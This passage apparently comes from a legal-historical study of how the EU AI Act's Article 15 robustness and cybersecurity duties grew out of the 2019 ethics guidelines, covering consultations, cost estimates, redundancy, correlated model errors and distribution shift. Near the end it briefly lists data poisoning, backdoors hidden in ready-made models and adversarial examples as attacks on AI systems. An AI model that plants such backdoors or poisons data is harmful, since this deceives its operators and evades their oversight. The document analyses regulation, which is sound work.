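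| Fallback plans | All three lists | Partly: backup or fail-safe plans are one possible way to achieve robustness |
| Resilience to attack | All three lists | Yes: measures against attacks, where appropriate |
| Red-teaming or penetration testing | ALTAI | No specific test |
| Control of systems that keep learning | All three lists | Partly: a duty to deal with feedback loops |
| Reproducibility | All three lists | None |
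| Dual use | Pilot list | None |
| Insurance | Pilot list | None |

The subjects with a counterpart in Article 15 are mostly properties of the system itself. Insurance would have been out of place there, because it pays for damage afterwards and does not make a system more robust. Dual use depends on what people do with a system. The absence of reproducibility is more surprising, because reproducibility is a technical property that the expert group had called critical. The 2018 question on fallback plans was stricter than the later law in one respect, since the group asked whether developers had tested the plans and Article 15 does not mention such tests.

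The overlap does not show that the Act's drafters worked from the list. Engineers in many fields measure accuracy, plan for failures and protect systems against attack, so a drafter could have chosen the same subjects without reading ALTAI. The overlap would be stronger evidence if the two texts shared unusual wording.

Since the Act became law, researchers have begun turning its duties back into questions. Working with a bank's developers and compliance staff, Punzi and colleagues used Articles 9 to 15 to write a set of questions for recruitment systems. They intend the set to help providers collect the evidence they need for a legal assessment. The expert group had never claimed that its own list could do this.

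The group had warned in the pilot list that completing it was not evidence of legal compliance. The European Commission also stated that the list created no legal rights or obligations towards third parties. In *How to complete ALTAI*, the group's members declined to guarantee that a system assessed with the list met even their own seven voluntary requirements. The company with the CV-screening tool could reuse its test reports when the Act's duties apply to it, but it could not submit its ALTAI score as proof of compliance with Article 15.

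## From voluntary principle to legal duty

On 8 April 2019, the day the expert group published its guidelines, the Commission adopted a communication, COM(2019) 168, that welcomed the seven requirements. A communication states policy but is not legally binding, so technical robustness and safety remained voluntary. Two years later the Commission proposed the AI Act, which would make a version of this requirement compulsory for high-risk systems.

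Gasparotti and Hoffmann (2019), in *Ethics Guidelines for AI*, summarised the communication for cep, a think tank in Freiburg. Under robustness, the Commission had repeated most of what the group wanted, including resilience to attack, a fallback plan and results reproducible under the same conditions. They called the guidelines a useful first step, but "too general and vague to be implemented directly". They agreed that an AI-controlled nuclear reactor needs stricter safety measures than a program that suggests music. But because the group had set no standard for either, they thought companies would be tempted to play down their risks and set themselves minimal standards. They wanted more precise guidelines, perhaps one set for each sector.

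The expert group also thought that guidelines were not enough. In its policy recommendations of 26 June 2019, it asked the EU to consider binding duties such as traceability, though Smuha mentions none on robustness. It also wanted the EU to explore binding rules for the "critical concerns" in its guidelines, including covert AI systems, the tracking of individuals and autonomous weapons. These concerns are about how people use AI, and even a perfectly robust system could raise all of them. The group's support for legislation therefore explains why the EU adopted a law better than it explains why the law covers robustness.

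### The White Paper and its critics

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's incoming president, had promised to propose AI legislation within her first 100 days. In February 2020 the European Commission instead published a White Paper setting out options. The White Paper reported, as a key result of the assessment list's pilot, that existing law already reflected a number of the seven requirements. It named transparency, traceability and human oversight as requirements that the law did not specifically cover in many sectors, but it did not name robustness.

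The Commission based its case for regulating robustness on product safety. It gave the example of a self-driving car that misidentifies an object on the road and causes an accident. EU law already required products to be safe, but it had no clear provisions on failures of this kind. The authorities that check products on the market might not know whether they could intervene, and they might lack the technical ability to inspect the system. Meanwhile, member states were starting to develop their own approaches. Denmark had a prototype data ethics seal, Malta had voluntary certification, and a German commission had called for five levels of regulation.

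Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, restate the White Paper's requirement of "robustness and accuracy". It had four elements:

- systems are robust and accurate throughout their lifecycle, or at least correctly reflect how accurate they are;
- their outcomes are reproducible;
- they can deal adequately with errors or inconsistencies;
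- they withstand open attacks and subtler attempts to manipulate data or algorithms.

The Commission replaced "safety" with "accuracy" in the name. Most of the rest is recognisably the expert group's requirement, reworded as duties that a law could impose.

More than 1,200 people and organisations responded to the consultation on the White Paper. Of these, 62% called robustness and accuracy very important and another 27% called it important. Every proposed requirement was rated important or very important by at least 83%. People who respond to a consultation on AI regulation will rarely say that accuracy is unimportant. The responses show that almost nobody objected to the principle, but they don't help with its wording.

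The written submissions were more useful. Renda and colleagues found several objections to this requirement in them. Some respondents pointed out that no system is always right, and wanted regulators to compare AI with the error rates of people doing the same job. Others said that the quality a system needs varies widely between fields. One claim was that nobody can really assess the accuracy of algorithms trained on so much data. This is too strong, because a developer can measure accuracy on a test set however large the training set was. The most detailed objections concerned reproducibility.

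In the consultation, the Commission also asked whether new requirements should apply only to high-risk systems. Respondents were divided, with 42.5% in favour and 30.6% doubtful. Small and large companies mostly supported the limit, while more civil society organisations opposed it than supported it. The Commission kept the limit.

### The impact assessment

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), which accompanied the proposal for the Act, compared a voluntary label, separate laws for particular uses, binding rules for high-risk systems and binding rules for all AI. The Commission based its proposal on a variant of the third option that added voluntary codes of conduct for systems that were not high-risk.

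The voluntary label and the binding rules would have used the same five requirements, one of which was "accuracy, robustness and security". Under the label, a company would have assessed its own system, possibly with ALTAI, and national authorities would have checked the result. The Commission could therefore have kept robustness voluntary without changing its content. Making it a legal duty was a decision about enforcement and did not require a new concept of robustness.

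The impact assessment also contains the clearest statement of where the requirements came from. The Commission wrote that all five were "derived from the Ethics Guidelines of the HLEG", its abbreviation for the expert group. We therefore don't have to rely on similar wording to trace Article 15's general subject to the 2019 guidelines. But the statement covers the requirement as a whole, so a particular phrase in the article could still have come from somewhere else. The Commission also pointed to the pilot, but participants in the pilot had only tried out a list of questions, which is a much weaker test than trying to comply with a law.

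Seven principles became five requirements partly because the Commission split some and moved others:

| Principle in the 2019 guidelines | What the Commission did with it in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Kept human oversight |
| Technical robustness and safety | Turned it into accuracy, robustness and security |
| Privacy and data governance | Kept data quality and governance; left privacy to data protection law |
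| Transparency | Divided it between information for users and documentation |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Dealt with non-discrimination through the data requirements |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Left it out as too vague and too hard to put into practice |
| Accountability | Dealt with it through documentation and other obligations |

The expert group had set no thresholds for robustness or environmental well-being, but this vagueness kept only environmental well-being from becoming a legal duty. One difference is that engineers already had ways to test whether a machine keeps working under stress. The Commission could therefore expect someone to write a standard for robustness, even if it could not write one itself.

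### What the Commission thought companies already did

The Commission described the five requirements as "already state-of-the-art for many diligent business operators". It was especially confident about robustness, arguing that even without a law, companies had to ensure "that their product actually works, i.e. robustness and accuracy". The requirement would therefore add costs only for companies that did not follow normal business practice.

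This treats robustness as much the same thing as working. The skin-cancer classifier works at the clinics where its developers tested it but fails with a new camera, and they could sell it in good faith without knowing that. A customer may notice such a failure only after months of use, if at all. Competition gives developers a strong reason to make a system perform well in a demonstration, but a weaker reason to look for the conditions in which it doesn't.

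Even if good companies already did all this, the Commission wanted a legal requirement because "substandard operators need to improve their procedures", a line Nolte and colleagues quote from an annex to the impact assessment. The Commission therefore saw the duty mainly as a way to bring weaker companies up to existing practice, and did not expect it to push the best ones further.

For a company starting from nothing, the Commission put the cost at €10,733 per AI system, a figure from Renda and colleagues:

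| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Staff time on accuracy | 1,205 minutes, or about 20 hours |
| Staff time on robustness | 2,405 minutes, or about 40 hours |
| Staff time on security | 1,140 minutes, or 19 hours |
| All staff time, at €32 an hour | €2,533 |
| Outside security testing | €5,000 |
| One-twentieth of a data scientist's time for a year | €3,200 |
| **Total** | **€10,733** |

The estimate looks low. Work on robustness includes searching for weaknesses, testing with adversarial examples, testing with outside experts and running trials in real conditions. If a test goes badly, the developers may have to retrain the model. A single trial in a hospital could use up the 40 hours. Most of the experts at a workshop on the study's cost estimates said €32 an hour was too little for AI specialists. The researchers also assumed 30 hours of outside testing at about €200 an hour, which comes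 to €6,000, but entered €5,000.

The estimate shows that the researchers had a fairly concrete idea of what robustness involves. Their list of activities is closer to what a machine-learning engineer would write than anything in the White Paper's four elements. However, little of this detail affected the Commission's headline figure, which put the ordinary cost of compliance at €6,000 to €7,000 per system by 2025. The Commission left robustness out because it assumed that properly run companies were already paying for it.

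### A principle in the form of product law

The Commission wrote the Act as product-safety law. Until the 1980s, the EU often put detailed technical specifications into such laws, which made the laws slow to write and soon out of date. In 1985 it developed the New Approach, in which legislators state only the essential requirements, meaning the result a product must achieve, and standards organisations work out the details. The EU revised the system in 2008 as the New Legislative Framework, and by 2021 it covered more than 20 sectors, from medical devices to electrical appliances.

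Under toy safety law, for example, toys for very young children must not be small enough to swallow or inhale. A European standard describes a small cylinder, and a toy fails if a loose part fits completely inside it. If scientists later find that the cylinder should be wider, the standards organisation can change it without a new law.

The European Commission wanted the same arrangement for AI. The Act would contain "only high-level requirements setting the objectives and the expected outcomes", and standards would supply technical solutions that experts could update as the technology changed. This explains why Article 15 is about as detailed as the guidelines. Gasparotti and Hoffmann had complained that companies could not apply the guidelines directly. The same complaint applies to an essential requirement until a standard exists, but in product law such requirements are deliberately vague.

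Putting the principle into product law also changed whom it addressed and what it required. The expert group had addressed everyone who develops, deploys or uses AI, whereas a product law mainly addresses whoever puts the product on the market. The group had also tied robustness to the ethical principle of preventing harm. Under the Act, a system must be robust before it is sold and remain so afterwards, and its provider must be able to prove it. The manufacturer of a classifier sold to a hospital cannot treat robustness as optional, and the hospital can no longer treat it as solely a matter for its own ethics committee.

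The proof is often less independent than the comparison with toys and medical devices suggests. The Commission planned outside assessment mainly for remote biometric identification and for AI in products that already needed it. Providers of most other high-risk systems would check their own. The company with the CV-screening tool would still assess its own tool, as it did with ALTAI, although an authority could now ask for the evidence and act if it was poor. For systems that did need outside assessment, Renda and colleagues estimated that the first one would take 49 hours. Robustness and accuracy took up 19 of these, more than any other requirement, including 15 for testing.

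A standard also cannot settle everything. Doctors can say which objects choke a child, and the cylinder can be designed accordingly. For the CV-screening tool, someone must decide how many suitable applicants it may wrongly reject, and how much worse it may do on unusual CVs, and still count as robust enough. A company can measure how often these errors happen, but whether they are acceptable is partly an ethical question. The legislators did not answer it in Article 15, leaving it to standards writers, providers and eventually the courts. The Commission also wanted the same requirements to cover AI that operates a machine and AI that ranks people, which left little room for more detail in the law itself.

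### Reproducibility and other losses

The 2021 proposal did not require reproducibility, which had got further through the process than anything else that was dropped. The expert group had called it critical, the Commission had repeated this in its communication, and the White Paper had made it one of four elements. Renda and colleagues still included it in their study, which they completed in the month of the proposal. In their cost table, they asked whether a company might have to redesign its business model to ensure reproducibility, and put a question mark instead of a sum.

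The Commission said it had left out some of the group's principles because they were too vague, too hard to put into practice or already covered by other laws. It did not list reproducibility among its examples. It most likely left reproducibility out because of objections raised in the consultation, though no document confirms this. Respondents said that developers who frequently release new versions would have to keep every old one. For a system that changes as it learns, developers would also have to recreate all the data and surroundings that had shaped it. Respondents warned that developers might end up using only very basic techniques.

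The second objection is strong. In the most ambitious version of SMIRK, the pedestrian-detection prototype, every car would retrain its own system each night, and recreating one car's system would require all the data it had ever learned from. The warning about basic techniques is weaker because it does not distinguish between two kinds of reproducibility. It is difficult to train a large neural network twice and get the same model. But once the model is fixed, its developers can usually run it again on the same photograph or CV and get the same answer, however complex the model is. The White Paper asked for reproducible "outcomes" without specifying which kind it meant. The Commission could have kept a narrower duty to reproduce individual decisions, the kind that would help a rejected job applicant.

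Article 15 does require systems to perform "consistently", but this is a weaker demand. Suppose the makers of the skin-cancer classifier replace it with a new version, and both versions get 950 of the same thousand photographs right. The accuracy is consistent, but if the two versions make their 50 mistakes on different photographs, 100 patients get a different answer from the new version than they would have from the old one.

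The removal of "safety" from the requirement's name matters less than it seems, because protecting health and safety became a purpose of the whole Act. Dual use and insurance, which the pilot questions covered, were also dropped.

### The Parliament and Article 4a

The European Parliament had wanted a law closer to the original principles. It cannot formally propose EU legislation, but it can ask the Commission to do so, and on 20 October 2020 it adopted a resolution with a draft regulation attached. According to the briefing *Artificial intelligence act*, the Parliament asked for "a legal framework of ethical principles" for developing, deploying and using AI, robotics and related technologies. A separate resolution that day dealt with liability for damage.

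The Commission's impact assessment summarised the Parliament's requirements for high-risk AI, which included human oversight, safety, transparency, accountability, non-discrimination, social responsibility, gender equality, environmental sustainability, privacy and a right to seek redress. The summary included safety but did not list robustness separately. The Commission rejected social responsibility and gender equality for the same reason as environmental well-being, and said that other laws covered privacy and redress or soon would. The two institutions still largely agreed on which uses were high-risk. Their main difference over the principles was that the Parliament wanted to write them into law more or less in full, while the Commission wanted only those it could turn into product requirements.

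In its position of June 2023, the Parliament proposed an Article 4a that would have applied the expert group's principles to all AI systems, including those outside the high-risk categories. A film recommender, for example, would have come under the principle of technical robustness and safety, even though Article 15 would not have applied to it. This scope was close to that of the 2019 guidelines, which were not limited to high-risk systems.

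The adopted Act omits Article 4a but mentions the seven principles in Recital 27, which describes the group's non-binding guidelines. The negotiators may have turned the Parliament's article into a recital, a common way to give one side some of what it wants without creating a duty. This inference is plausible but not established. It fits the order of events, in which the Commission reduced the principles to five requirements in 2021, the Parliament brought back the group's principles in 2023, and the final text of 2024 mentioned all seven without making them binding. However, the overlap between Article 4a and Recital 27 is weak evidence, because any restatement of the same guidelines would have covered the same subjects.

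### Is "technical robustness" a leftover?

Nolte and colleagues explain the recital differently. They note that Article 15 uses the term "robustness", while Recital 27 uses "technical robustness" and includes resilience to attack, which the article treats as cybersecurity. They suggest that the recital may be a "remnant" of a time when the drafters were still working from the 2019 guidelines and had not yet separated robustness from cybersecurity.

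The name comes from the guidelines, as one would expect, since the recital openly refers to them and sets out what the group's principles mean. The inclusion of resilience to attack is also to be expected, because the expert group had kept security inside robustness, against CISPA's advice, and a fair summary of its principle has to do the same. Both features can be explained without assuming that the drafters forgot to update an old text.

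The wording of the definition also counts against the idea that the recital is a remnant. The guidelines discuss data poisoning, model leakage and attacks on software and hardware. The recital refers to resilience "against attempts to alter the use or performance of the AI system", which is much closer to Article 15(5) than to anything in the group's requirement. So this part of the recital does not appear to come from the 2019 text, even though the recital is about that text. If the recital came from Article 4a, it would date from late in the negotiations, and nearly all of it would be too recent to be a remnant.

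The suggestion fits Recital 75 better, since that recital explains Article 15 itself and also uses the term "technical robustness". Nolte and colleagues find this puzzling and wonder whether the drafters borrowed the term from Recital 27. A simpler explanation is that the Commission was already using the group's adjective. It wrote in the White Paper, a year before it proposed the Act, that AI systems "must be technically robust and accurate".

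They also consider that the difference may be intentional, with "robustness" in the article covering organisational as well as technical measures. Paragraph 4 does require both. But the expert group's "technical" requirement had already included asking a human operator to take over when a system fails, which is at least partly an organisational measure, so the word "technical" had never clearly excluded such measures.

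## Errors, faults and back-up plans

Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to withstand "errors, faults or inconsistencies". Two of the three nouns come from the opening sentence on robustness in the expert group's 2018 draft. The group cut that sentence before it published the 2019 guidelines, but the Commission kept using the words.

### How a deleted phrase survived

On the day the guidelines came out, the European Commission adopted a communication welcoming them, *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which summarises each of the seven requirements. Its paragraph on robustness opens with a slightly shortened version of the sentence that the High-Level Expert Group on AI had removed. In 2018 the group had asked for algorithms robust enough to deal with errors or inconsistencies in the "design, development, execution, deployment and use phase", and able to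 "adequately cope with erroneous outcomes". The Commission replaced the five phases with "all life cycle phases" and kept nearly everything else, in the same order.

That much shared wording is unlikely to be a coincidence. Whoever wrote the summary probably worked from the 2018 draft, or from an unpublished version that still contained the sentence. The group delivered its revised text in March 2019, so officials may have started on the summary before receiving it, though this is a guess.

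Ten months later, the White Paper called for systems that can "adequately deal with errors or inconsistencies during all life cycle phases". The last four words match the communication but not the draft, so the communication is more likely the immediate source. The Commission was right to name the 2019 guidelines as the origin of its requirements as a whole, but this wording did not come from the final version of the guidelines.

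Neither the group nor the Commission explained what they meant by "inconsistency". It could mean a contradiction in the input, such as a CV with two different graduation dates, a system giving two answers to the same question, or a mismatch between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The clause would cover distribution shift only under the last reading.

CSER's *Response to the European Commission’s consultation on AI*, which addressed the White Paper, recommended interpreting robustness by asking whether a system "in fact adequately deals with errors (safety) and attacks (security)". CSER is the Cambridge centre whose researchers had already advised the expert group. Article 15 also separates errors from attacks, but the White Paper had already listed the two separately, so the response may have had no effect on Article 15's structure.

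### The leaked draft

Among the public texts, "faults" first appears in a version of the proposal that leaked before publication. *Proposition de Reglement UE du 21 avril 2021* (2021), a post on the French law blog hervecausse.info, reproduces it. The leaked text is undated and partly unfinished, with a note to add a list of products. It is very probably genuine, because it closely resembles the official proposal.

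Its Article 12 already contains most of the later clause. It requires systems to be resilient to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" within themselves or their environment, particularly those arising from interaction with people or other systems. So between February 2020 and April 2021 someone added "faults" and the words on environment and interaction, but no public document explains why.

The Commission softened the clause in two ways before it published the proposal. The leaked draft required "a high level of robustness", while the proposal required an appropriate level. The leaked draft also stated that robustness "shall be achieved through technical redundancy solutions", and the Commission changed "shall" to "may". Under the earlier wording, even the company with the CV-screening tool would have needed some form of redundancy, although it could have chosen one that suited the circumstances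 and risks.

One recital in the leaked text lists the expert group's seven requirements in a footnote, and another begins with "Building upon the key requirements developed by the High-Level Expert Group" in square brackets. The brackets presumably mark wording the drafters had not settled. They evidently knew the group's list well but hadn't decided whether to present the law as based on it.

### From fallback plan to redundancy

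The expert group had suggested that, under the fallback plan, a system in trouble could switch from a statistical procedure to fixed rules, or ask a human operator before continuing. In a separate section on methods, the group also wanted a mechanism for "fail-safe shutdown", after which the system could resume work.

In its communication, the Commission reduced this to a duty to have "a fall-back plan in case of problems". The White Paper left the plan out of its four elements of robustness. Such plans returned in the leaked draft as "backup or fail-safe plans", now as an example of technical redundancy.

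Redundancy means having more parts than a system needs for normal work, so that a spare can take over. A hospital's emergency generator is a backup of this kind, because it keeps the lights on when the main supply fails. A fail-safe design stops the service instead. Many trains, for instance, have brakes that come on automatically when air pressure drops. A system can fail safely without any spare parts, so a fail-safe plan is an odd example of redundancy.

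Switching to fixed rules counts as a backup, but asking a human fits better under the Act's separate requirement of human oversight. In the leaked draft, that requirement already included a "stop" button that let a person "safely and instantly interrupt the operation" of a system. The Act therefore covers stopping in both Article 14, where a person stops the system, and Article 15, where the system can stop itself.

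Recital 75, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls the second kind of stop a fail-safe plan. One trigger for it is a system operating outside "certain predetermined boundaries". This idea had appeared in earlier documents under other headings. In its 2018 draft, the expert group wanted developers to check that a model operates "in well-understood and predictable bounds", and it suggested a separate process to monitor those limits. The White Paper gave the example of a driverless car that stops in poor visibility because its sensors become less reliable, but listed it under human oversight.

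The car illustrates the recital well. Its developers decide in advance how much visibility the sensors need, and the car does not drive when visibility is lower. The safety cage in SMIRK, the pedestrian-detection prototype, has a harder task because it must detect whether an image differs too much from the training data. Engineers set operating limits for many kinds of machine, so the earlier passages do not prove that the recital's idea came from the expert group.

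### Two copies of one model

"Fault", "redundancy", "backup" and "fail-safe" are ordinary terms in aircraft, railway and computer engineering. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) set out the usual definitions in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. A fault is the cause of an error, an error is a wrong state inside the system, and a failure occurs when the error makes the system's service go wrong. In a drug pump, for instance, a damaged memory chip (the fault) changes a stored number (the error), and the patient gets the wrong dose (the failure).

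Article 15 borrows some of this vocabulary without the definitions. It lists errors and faults as alternatives, omits failures and keeps "inconsistencies" from the 2018 draft. The most likely explanation is that someone familiar with product safety added engineering terms to a phrase the Commission already had. That would fit the Commission's decision to write the Act as product-safety law, but this is an inference from the wording.

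Redundancy works well against breakdowns because separate parts seldom break at the same time. Suppose a server is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If a second server is down just as often but for unrelated reasons, both are down 0.01% of the time, or less than an hour a year.

The mistakes of a trained model are different. The skin-cancer classifier gets 50 of 1,000 test photographs wrong. Suppose the hospital runs a second model beside it that also makes 50 mistakes, and a doctor looks at every photograph on which the two disagree. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes:

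| Second model | Photographs both get wrong | Photographs sent to the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | 50 | 0 |
| Different model that shares 30 of the mistakes | 30 | 40 |
| Different model with independent mistakes | 2.5 on average | 95 on average |

An identical copy protects the hospital if a server crashes, but it doesn't catch any wrong diagnoses. If the mistakes were independent, the second model would repeat only 5% of the first model's 50 mistakes, so nearly all of them would reach the doctor. The middle row is more realistic, because different models often learn from similar data and some photographs are difficult for all of them. When one cause makes several parts fail at once, safety engineers call it a common-cause failure.

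*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in language models. The study compared more than 350 models and found that, on one benchmark, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The researchers also tested CV screening, where a company that checks its tool against another supplier's model may therefore get less protection than it expects.

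The expert group's two fallbacks, fixed rules and human operators, are better backups than a duplicate model. They also make mistakes, but for different reasons, so they are less likely to fail on the same cases. The phrase "technical redundancy solutions" covers both these alternatives and a useless duplicate. Nolte and colleagues point out that Article 15 regulates the whole AI system, and that every component should contribute to its robustness, particularly when others fail. A provider can therefore rely on a rule-based check outside the model instead of making the model itself fail less often.

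### Who added "as resilient as possible"

The 2021 proposal required systems to be resilient to errors, faults or inconsistencies, with no qualification. The later versions show where the rest of the wording came from:

| Version | Required resilience | Means |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 proposal | Resilient | Redundancy is one possible way and may include backup or fail-safe plans |
| Council position, December 2022 | Unchanged | Unchanged in the article; a recital describes systems that interrupt their own operation |
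| Parliament position, June 2023 | "As resilient as possible" | Technical and organisational measures; providers may use redundancy, with input from users where necessary |
| The Act, June 2024 | "As resilient as possible" | Technical and organisational measures; redundancy as in the 2021 proposal |

The Parliament introduced both new phrases in one amendment, which required technical and organisational measures to make systems as resilient as possible. In the final text published by the European Commission, the measures have their own sentence: "Technical and organisational measures shall be taken in this regard." The negotiators dropped the Parliament's reference to input from users.

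"Technical and organisational measures" was already a stock phrase in EU law. The General Data Protection Regulation uses it for the security of personal data, and the leaked draft of the Act used it for human oversight. The Parliament extended it to robustness. For the skin-cancer classifier, an organisational measure could be training nurses to photograph skin in the same light, or asking clinics to tell the manufacturer before they change cameras.

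Recital 75 combines the two institutions' texts. The Council supplied the passage on systems that safely interrupt their operation. The adopted version puts the general call for technical and organisational measures first, then gives the Council's technical solutions as an example.

Nolte and colleagues interpret "as resilient as possible" as a strict standard that specifies what the "appropriate level" of robustness in paragraph 1 means. They also consider it stricter than paragraph 5, under which systems need only be "resilient" against attack. One possible reason, they suggest, is that providers have more control over accidental problems than over attackers.

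The drafting history supports the opposite reading of the contrast with paragraph 5. In 2021 the Commission had written "resilient" in both places, and the Parliament added "as possible" only to the clause on errors. No trained model can fully meet a literal duty to be resilient, so the addition looks more like a concession than a tightening. It could still be demanding in practice if an authority asked a provider why it had not done more. Nolte and colleagues accept that "possible" has limits, since the Act takes account of the state of the art and allows some risk to remain.

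### New photographs and damaged photographs

By the time the Commission published its proposal in April 2021, machine-learning researchers had already measured how much a model's accuracy can fall without any attack, breakdown or programming mistake. Two of the best-known experiments date from early 2019, too late to have had much influence on the expert group's guidelines.

Both used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories that researchers had used for years to compare image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) wanted to know whether the models had become good at recognising objects or only at that one test. They made a new test set of 10,000 photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took images from the same photo-sharing website and again paid online workers to confirm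 the labels.

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, as much as several years of research had gained. The models that had done best on the old test generally also did best on the new one, so the researchers concluded that overfitting to the old test was not the main cause. They thought the new photographs were slightly harder. The drop disappeared when they chose only the images that workers had recognised most reliably, which suggests that a small difference in how people selected the photographs had caused it.

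Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) later disputed part of this result in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. The workers' judgements were noisy, and using them to match the two test sets had made the new one harder than Recht and colleagues intended. After correcting for this, only about 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, so the models were less fragile than the full drop suggested. The episode also shows that even specialists who are trying to make two datasets alike can find it difficult to tell whether they have succeeded.

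In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet's test photographs, including blur, snow, fog, digital noise and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. They did not let the models train on these effects. The changes imitated what bad weather or a poor camera might do and, unlike adversarial examples, were not designed to fool any particular model.

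"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" compared how image-recognition models from several years of research handled undamaged and damaged photographs. AlexNet, from 2012, got 43.5% of the undamaged photographs wrong, while ResNet-50, from 2015, got 23.9% wrong. ResNet-50 also made fewer mistakes on the damaged photographs, but the damage added about as many mistakes to its total as to AlexNet's. Researchers had made the models more accurate without making them much better at coping with the damage itself.

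Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) report in *LAION-C* that recent models score so well on tests like Hendrycks and Dietterich's that the tests no longer clearly distinguish between them. One reason is that companies now train models on enormous numbers of web images, including blurred and compressed ones. A model may therefore score well because it has seen similar damage in training. To test this, the researchers designed six distortions that even web-scale collections were unlikely to contain.

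The new distortions were hard for people as well as for the models, including GPT-4o and Gemini. The best models matched or outperformed the best human observers, which reversed the usual result in earlier comparisons. This progress may not reach every high-risk system. A manufacturer that trains a small classifier on photographs from a few clinics does not automatically get the benefits of training on billions of images.

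### Whether a new camera is an inconsistency

In the example from the beginning, the skin-cancer classifier's accuracy fell from 95% to 80% when a clinic bought a camera that made skin look redder. The camera was not faulty, and neither the clinic nor the software's programmers made an error. Paragraph 4 covers the case only if the difference between the training photographs and the new ones counts as an "inconsistency", or if the model's wrong answers count as errors. Both readings are possible, but these words were not an obvious choice for describing distribution shift.

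Recital 75 strengthens this case. It refers to undesirable behaviour that results from "limitations within the systems or the environment", and its examples include "unexpected situations" as well as errors, faults and inconsistencies. If a model cannot handle redder photographs, that is a limitation of the system, and the new camera may well be unexpected. The recital also mentions biased outputs and harm to fundamental rights, so it does not confine robustness to physical breakdowns.

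Nolte and colleagues also link paragraph 4 to research on data shifts and noise. They offer the link as a simple guide for comparing legal and technical terms, and they note that robustness is a new term in EU legislation, so courts have no settled meaning to rely on. Their reading is still the better one, because if paragraph 4 excluded distribution shift, a provider could meet the robustness requirement with spare servers and careful error handling while ignoring one of the most common reasons trained models fail.

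Other parts of the Act address some of the same problems. The leaked draft already required training data to suit the "specific geographical, behavioural or functional setting" in which people would use the system, and Article 10 of the Act has a similar rule. A manufacturer that knows its customers use three types of camera should therefore collect photographs from all three before it trains the model. Article 15(1) also requires consistent performance throughout the system's lifecycle, which would matter if a fourth type came on the market later.

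The fail-safe plans in Recital 75 would help with that fourth camera only if the system detected the change. The software can reject a dark or badly blurred photograph as an obvious anomaly, but a slightly redder one looks normal, and the model may classify it with as much confidence as before. The manufacturer would probably discover the problem only by comparing the model's classifications with later biopsy results from that clinic.

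## Why protection against attacks became a cybersecurity duty

The expert group and the White Paper both treated resistance to attack as part of robustness. In the 2021 proposal, the Commission gave attacks a paragraph of their own under the name of cybersecurity, and robustness kept only errors, faults and inconsistencies. (The paragraph on attacks was number 4 in the proposal and became number 5 when the legislators added the one on benchmarks.)

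CISPA had recommended a similar change in 2019, but the Commission probably had a more practical motive, which had to do with certificates.

### Two recitals that disagreed

At first, the Commission did not clearly separate robustness from cybersecurity. The European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy* (2022) prints the Commission's proposed recitals beside the committee's amendments. Recital 50 of the proposal included resilience against "malicious actions that may compromise the security of the AI system" in technical robustness. Recital 51 treated attacks as a matter of cybersecurity, so adversarial examples could be placed under either heading.

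The most likely explanation is that Recital 50 kept the expert group's broad idea of robustness after the article had dropped it. Nolte and colleagues' suggestion of a "remnant" therefore fits this recital better than Recital 27. The legislators later removed malicious actions from the robustness recital, now Recital 75, and left attacks to Recital 76. The Commission gave no reason for the new arrangement in either of its two recitals.

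### The Cybersecurity Act and its certificates

The EU's Cybersecurity Act, Regulation (EU) 2019/881, came into force in June 2019, two months after the expert group published its guidelines. It gave ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, a permanent mandate. It also created a framework for certification schemes, under which a company can have a digital product tested once and use the certificate in every member state.

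In Article 42 of the 2021 proposal, the Commission linked the two laws. If a high-risk system has a certificate under one of these schemes, authorities presume that it meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as the certificate covers them. This rule is much easier to apply if the law identifies which requirements are about cybersecurity. If the Commission had left attacks under robustness, a company with a security certificate would have had to argue over how much of the robustness requirement the certificate covered. This is the best available explanation for moving attacks out of robustness, but it is an inference, and the Commission could have written the same rule for "resistance to attack" without changing any headings.

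Researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, had already connected AI with the Cybersecurity Act in January 2020. In *Robustness and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence*, Hamon, Junklewitz and Sanchez (2020) wrote that AI systems fell within the law's scope. They warned that extending certification to AI would not be straightforward, because threats vary with how a system is used and no tools could properly guarantee its behaviour. They also asked whether the certificate of a system that keeps learning should expire, since the system might behave very differently after a few updates.

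They were discussing certification of robustness as a whole. The tests they proposed covered known vulnerabilities, unusual cases and data from outside the training set, so such a certificate could have covered the clinic's new camera. The Commission's Article 42, by contrast, applied only to cybersecurity.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was already working on attacks against AI before the Commission published its proposal. *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Challenges* (ENISA, 2020) classified threats to AI by the assets they affect and presented the result as a foundation for future cybersecurity policy. Recital 51 of the proposal similarly describes data poisoning as an attack on training data and adversarial attacks as attacks on trained models. The resemblance does not prove that the drafters used ENISA's report, because security specialists routinely begin with a list of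 assets.

### Three vulnerabilities in the same order

The Commission's 2021 list of weaknesses peculiar to AI had three items. Hamon and colleagues had used the same three as headings, in the same order, in their section on the vulnerabilities of machine learning:

| Research centre's heading and explanation, January 2020 | 2021 proposal |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning: an attacker introduces false data during training, or hides a backdoor in a ready-made model | Attacks that manipulate the training dataset ("data poisoning") |
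| Crafting of adversarial examples: an attacker designs inputs that the model will misclassify | Inputs designed to make the model err ("adversarial examples") |
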